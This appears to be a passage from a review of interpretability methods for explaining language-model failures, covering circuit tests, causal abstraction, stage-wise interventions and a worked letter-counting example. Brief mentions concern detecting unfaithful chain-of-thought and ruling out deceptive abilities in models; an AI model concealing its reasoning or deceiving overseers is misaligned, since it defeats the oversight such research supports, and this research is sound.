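*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) follows an answer back through the text the model wrote before it. When asked whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines, Gemma 2 9B writes that Harry Potter is a fictional character, that fictional characters cannot book flights, and that the answer is therefore no.

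They start with the final "no" and use activation patching to find the five heads with the largest direct effect on it. They then find the two earlier tokens those heads attend to most, and repeat the procedure from those tokens. The trace leads from "no" to "cannot", then to "fictional" and "Harry Potter". At each of these tokens, they use the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder to examine what the model computes, and they remove the important components to check their role.

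Wang and colleagues found the same three stages across 1,000 questions from each of three common-sense datasets. At the subject's name, the model gathers many associated facts, such as that Harry Potter is a wizard and is fictional. When it writes the property, attention heads retrieve several candidates and MLPs rank them. Later heads and MLPs turn the chosen property into a conclusion. Many wrong answers arose during the ranking, where the model had the relevant fact but picked another. They report large improvements after fine-tuning or steering the components responsible.

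This improves on single-token explanations because the trace includes the model's own sentences and locates a failure at a particular point in them. But each link treats the tokens that received the most attention as the source of the information, without explaining why the heads attended to them. Keeping only five heads and two tokens per step could also miss a decision spread over many heads. The example answers in the prompts gave the models' reasoning a regular form, so the same kind of token could be compared across questions, but a web agent's output varies much more. As with the counting repairs, an improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that those components caused the original errors.

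*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes a related approach. An ordinary attribution graph ends at the candidates for one next token, but this method builds graphs for selected tokens in the written reasoning and condenses them into sentence-level graphs. Because it relies on transcoder-based circuit tracing, it would also leave attention unexplained unless researchers add one of the newer remedies.

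### Intervening at each stage of generation

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes to test every stage between the prompt and the finished text, including those outside the neural network. For each stage j, a researcher changes something there, lets the rest of the process run and compares the error rates:

Δⱼ = (error rate without the change) − (error rate with the change).

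If Δⱼ is not zero, the system is sensitive to that change. The table shows how this could work for letter counting.

| Stage | Possible change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Split the same word into different tokens | Whether tokenization affects the count |
| Internal computation | Patch a vector at a chosen layer and position | Whether a proposed mechanism affects the count |
| Choice of token | Keep the scores but change how the software picks a token | Whether the model scores the answers badly or the software chooses badly |
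| Written text | Insert a correct, slightly wrong or irrelevant spelling of the word | Whether the model uses what it has written |

Some earlier experiments fit this scheme. Garcia, for example, restricted the retrained model's output to digits, which changed only the choice of token and greatly improved the model's counting of objects.

Boman stresses that a lower error rate doesn't identify a unique cause. A change to the input affects every later stage, and a change to one stage can make up for a fault in another. Spelling out a word may help a model count its letters even if the original fault lies in the readout.

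The average can also hide an effect. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, one setting of the intervention corrected 6 missed hazards but made the model miss 6 others it had detected before. Δ for the hazards would be zero, although 12 answers changed. Researchers would need to report corrections and new errors separately, as that study did.

Boman reports no results yet, so the proposal's main contribution is a set of experiments that could separate explanations that current methods cannot. Suppose a web agent writes a plan to search for a Tesla and then invents a search box. A researcher could keep the page fixed, replace only the written plan with one to open the "Shop" menu, and let the agent continue. If the agent then picks the existing link, the original plan helped cause the error. If it still invents a search box, the error must come from the rest of the prompt or from how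 the model turns a plan into an action.

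## What a complete explanation of a failure would need

An experiment like the one with the web agent's plan can show that a change prevents an error, but whether it also explains the error depends on what counts as an explanation. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation in science names the parts of a system, describes how they interact, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it. Researchers have proposed several tests to make these requirements precise.

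### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit they identified in GPT-2 small, a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. All three use F, the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the repeated name's. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
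- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v matters at least once K is gone.

The completeness test detects backup mechanisms missing from a circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, A and B, and either one alone gives the correct name a lead of 3 logits. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But if researchers ablate A in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while B keeps the model's lead at 3. This gap shows that the circuit is missing a mechanism. The minimality test uses the set K for a similar reason, because removing A has no effect unless B is also removed.

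The names circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 logits, compared with the model's lead of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that lower a name's score had a gap of only 0.1. The smaller circuit was the better explanation by faithfulness alone, but it failed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

Nobody can run the completeness test in full, since 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets. The larger circuit passed when Wang and colleagues chose the sets at random or by group. But when they searched for sets that would make the circuit and the model differ, they found one with a difference of 3.09 logits, almost as large as the model's lead. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several groups, and they could not say what the sets had in common.

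All three criteria average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right. A circuit can therefore do well on all three criteria and still have low error agreement. To explain failures, researchers could calculate F on the failed prompts alone, where it is negative, and repeat all three tests on those prompts.

### Matching the model to a simpler algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction can be used to test a claim about the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that a model implements an algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to part of the model's internal state, and changing that part affects the model in the same way that the corresponding change to the variable affects the algorithm.

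Their main example is a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. A simple algorithm for it has three steps:

1. Check whether the first pair matches, and call the result B₁.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and call the result B₂.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

In a small hand-built network, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if x₁ and x₂ match, and one of them is 1 if they don't, so together they encode B₁, whether the first pair matches. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the network answers no because only the second pair matches. If a researcher replaces these two neurons' values with those from a run on 1, 1, 0, 0, then under the algorithm the answer should change to yes, and it does.

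An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a proposed algorithm has to predict the network's answer after every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. In networks that learned a puzzle from examples, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the space of activations, which lets a variable correspond to a combination of neurons.

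A rotation is a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any map at all, they can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, provided the network is large enough, every layer preserves all the information about the input, and every layer can still lead to every output. Under these conditions, researchers can't use the test to tell which algorithm the network uses.

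The experiments, unlike the proof, also covered networks that can't do the task. A flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy on the pairs puzzle even for networks with random weights. On the task of choosing between two names, its accuracy was nearly perfect for untrained language models and high for two small trained models that had never learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a trained model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but a model may not store everything linearly.

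The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting, and it may be impossible to learn from limited data or may fail on new inputs. In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map gives researchers real control over the network, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces using the algorithm above, they should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map fitted to the tested inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

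They also discuss how such an explanation could handle a mistake. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different objects. That pair puts it into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, so it answers wrongly. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair as matching. But a second algorithm, which includes the mistake as an exception, fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm nothing went wrong. The first algorithm fits less closely, but one could prefer it because it is simpler and predicts more. An explanation of a failure therefore has to describe what the model normally does and where it departs from this, rather than aim only for the closest fit.

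### When several explanations pass

Even strict tests can leave many candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for matches. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

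As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so large models, which learn many tasks, might have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

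Two explanations of a failure can agree on every prompt tested so far but imply different repairs, and a developer then has to know which one is right. If the explanation is needed only for prediction, two theories that make the same predictions may serve equally well, as two formulations of classical mechanics do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit a neural network. The allowed explanations may be too flexible, in which case researchers should restrict them. The network may also contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, in which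 case researchers need more targeted interventions.

It also recommends running the same analysis on systems that can't contain the proposed mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights. The chance that the real model's result would beat those from 20 randomised models by luck alone is 1/21, or just under 5%. If several explanations remain after such tests, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

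### Levels of explanation and gaps in a mechanism

Two explanations of the same failure can be compatible. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain how a system processes information, and each level suggests a different kind of fault.

| Level | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem is the system solving, and why? | A model told to do 2-back does 1-back |
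| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | A model adding from left to right estimates the carry imprecisely |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | The layers that could look up the second fact have already run |

An explanation at one level leaves questions at other levels unanswered. If we know that a model does 1-back, we can predict which letter it will name, but we still don't know how its attention heads find that letter. Méloux and colleagues kept the level fixed in their search, so their candidate explanations contradict one another rather than describing different levels.

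The philosopher Carl Craver calls an account of a mechanism a sketch if it leaves gaps and covers them with filler terms, such as "process" or "encode". A how-possibly account describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and a how-actually account describes the one that does. Craver's main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve cell. The equations predicted the impulse well, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. Later researchers supplied the explanation by discovering how channels in the cell membrane let ions through.

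Some of the best results on model failures are also incomplete explanations. The formula for addition errors fits the error rates well, but nobody has located the circuit that produces the errors. The claim that late layers "suppress" a correct count is a sketch until someone shows which components do this and what triggers them. The example with a two-number vector and three rows of an unembedding matrix is a how-possibly account of a model that holds a count but doesn't write it.

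### How much explanation is enough

Some researchers want complete mechanistic understanding, a goal that Barez and colleagues call "ambitious" interpretability and list as one of six orientations in the field. The best argument for it is that a partial account can't show that something is absent. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that anyone could rule out deceptive abilities in a model without understanding how it makes decisions. Likewise, to guarantee that a model will never again make a particular ordinary mistake, a developer would have to know every mechanism that could produce it.

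Researchers can already record every number in an open model's forward pass. That record is complete in the literal sense, but it doesn't explain why the model fails. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that scientists with perfect access to every neuron in a brain would still have to work out how thinking happens. An explanation has to leave things out so that people can follow it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, and even the original names circuit has 26 attention heads. It is more realistic to ask that an explanation of one stated failure cover whatever makes the difference between failing and succeeding.

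Orgad and colleagues propose calling a finding actionable if it guides people towards a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They judge actionability by how concretely researchers describe the action and how well they have tested it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Researchers score high when they specify a change and show that it works better than prompting or fine-tuning, carries over to other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

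Their best argument is that acting on a finding tests it. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis will often fail, whereas the error can go unnoticed for years if nobody acts on the diagnosis. They also think the field doesn't reward such tests enough. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

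But a repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong, as with the retrained rows for the digits. A diagnosis can also be right and offer no practical repair, for example if the model needs more layers. Orgad and colleagues accept part of this, and ask separately whether an explanation identifies the components that cause the behaviour. They also agree with David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody can predict which findings will be useful. A tested repair is therefore strong evidence for an explanation if the explanation predicted that this repair would work and others would not.

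Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, would first establish what models do before looking at their internals. They imagine a new architecture, the "Newformer", that outperforms transformers and has no attention. Methods that examine attention heads would be useless for it, just as methods for inspecting the gates in older recurrent networks did not carry over to transformers. Descriptions of behaviour would still apply, and they can also tell researchers where to look inside a model. For example, the observation that transformers copy text from their input helped researchers find the attention heads that do the copying.

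Among descriptions of behaviour, Holtzman and colleagues favour the most parsimonious. If B is a rule that predicts something about a model's output, they look for the rule that minimises

length(B) + α · H(output | B),

where H is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the rule has made its prediction, and α sets how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 1, 2 or 3, each about equally often. A list of its answers takes about 1,585 bits. A rule that takes 100 bits to state and predicts 95% of the answers leaves about 336 bits of uncertainty, assuming that its misses split evenly between the other two numbers. With α = 1,000, the rule's total is 436 bits, so it is a much better description than the list, although the list is never wrong.

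The study of GPT-2's "keys" prompts skipped this step by not reporting the wrong answers, so it is unclear which failure needs explaining.

A description of behaviour can't replace an explanation. The rule "this model almost always answers 1" is short and accurate for some of the models that failed to count letters, but it is consistent with every proposed cause. Holtzman and colleagues argue for describing behaviour first so that the descriptions can guide the search for mechanisms, which seems right.

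### Six requirements for explaining a failure

These standards mostly complement one another. The five questions at the start of this report help researchers find where a fault lies. They can then check a proposed explanation against six requirements.

1. **Which inputs trigger the failure?** The explanation should also say which similar inputs do not. It is strongest when it predicts failures that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that repeating both names would mislead GPT-2, though they concede that someone could have found such prompts without it.
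2. **Which wrong answer results?** An explanation that predicts only that the model will fail is compatible with many mechanisms.
3. **By what steps does the model reach that answer?** Each step should name the components involved and what they compute, and should predict the result of interventions. The tests should include a control, and should look for backups as the completeness test does.
4. **What change would prevent the failure?** Researchers should report how many right answers the change spoils and whether a simpler remedy does as well.
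5. **Does the account hold for new prompts and other models?** If it holds for only one model, it may still be correct, but its scope is narrower.
6. **Why did training produce the failure?** Without an answer, nobody can say whether the failure will return after further training or appear in the next model.

Researchers rarely meet the last requirement. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has backup heads because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this. The two-hop study with invented facts is an exception, because its researchers controlled the training data.

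Not every purpose requires all six. A company that just wants to send difficult questions to a better model needs only the first, but a developer who wants to change how the next model is trained needs the sixth.

### The checklist applied to a wrong letter count

Suppose a model says that "strawberry" contains two r's. It reads the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". A researcher proposes that the model detects only whether each token contains an r, then counts the tokens that do. "Str" and "berry" both contain an r, so the model answers 2 instead of 3. The results in the table are invented.

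| Requirement | Imagined evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The model fails on 270 of 300 words with a repeated letter inside one token, but on only 15 of 300 other words | Yes |
| Wrong answer | In 240 of the 270 errors, the answer equals the number of tokens that contain the letter | Mostly |
| Steps | Replacing the vector at "berry" with one from a token with a single r leaves the answer at 2, and one from a token without an r lowers it to 1 | Partly |
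| Prevention | Splitting "berry" into "ber" and "ry" gives the right answer, and similar splits correct 230 of the 270 errors and spoil 5 right answers | Yes |
| New cases | The pattern holds for new words and other wordings, but nobody has tested a second model | Partly |
| Training | The researcher guesses that ordinary text rarely requires a model to count repeated letters within a token | No |

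This would be a better explanation than most of those in the counting studies, because it predicts both the failures and the wrong answers. It is still a sketch in Craver's sense. The swaps support the claim that each token contributes at most one to the total, but they don't show which components add up the contributions or turn the total into a digit. Probes have recovered letter counts from single tokens in real models, so the researcher would also have to show that the model ignores this more exact information, for example by changing it and finding that the answer stays the same.

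Another possible explanation is that the model treats a doubled letter within a token as one letter. This predicts the same answer for "strawberry" and the same improvement when "berry" is split between the two r's. The word "banana" can separate the two explanations if the model reads it as a single token. The researcher's explanation predicts that the model will find one "a", while the alternative predicts the correct answer, three. If most of the 300 words contain doubled letters, the numbers in the table support both explanations about equally.

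Asking the model to spell the word out might prevent as many errors as splitting tokens, and people could try it without knowing about the tokens. For the explanation to show practical value in Orgad and colleagues' comparison with simpler methods, splitting tokens would have to work better or use fewer resources.

The guess about training needs its own experiment. The researcher could train two small models on the same text, but give one of them additional examples that state how often a letter occurs within a single token. The other should get the same number of additional examples, but about words in which no token repeats the letter. If both models count tokens instead of letters, a lack of the first kind of example was not the cause.
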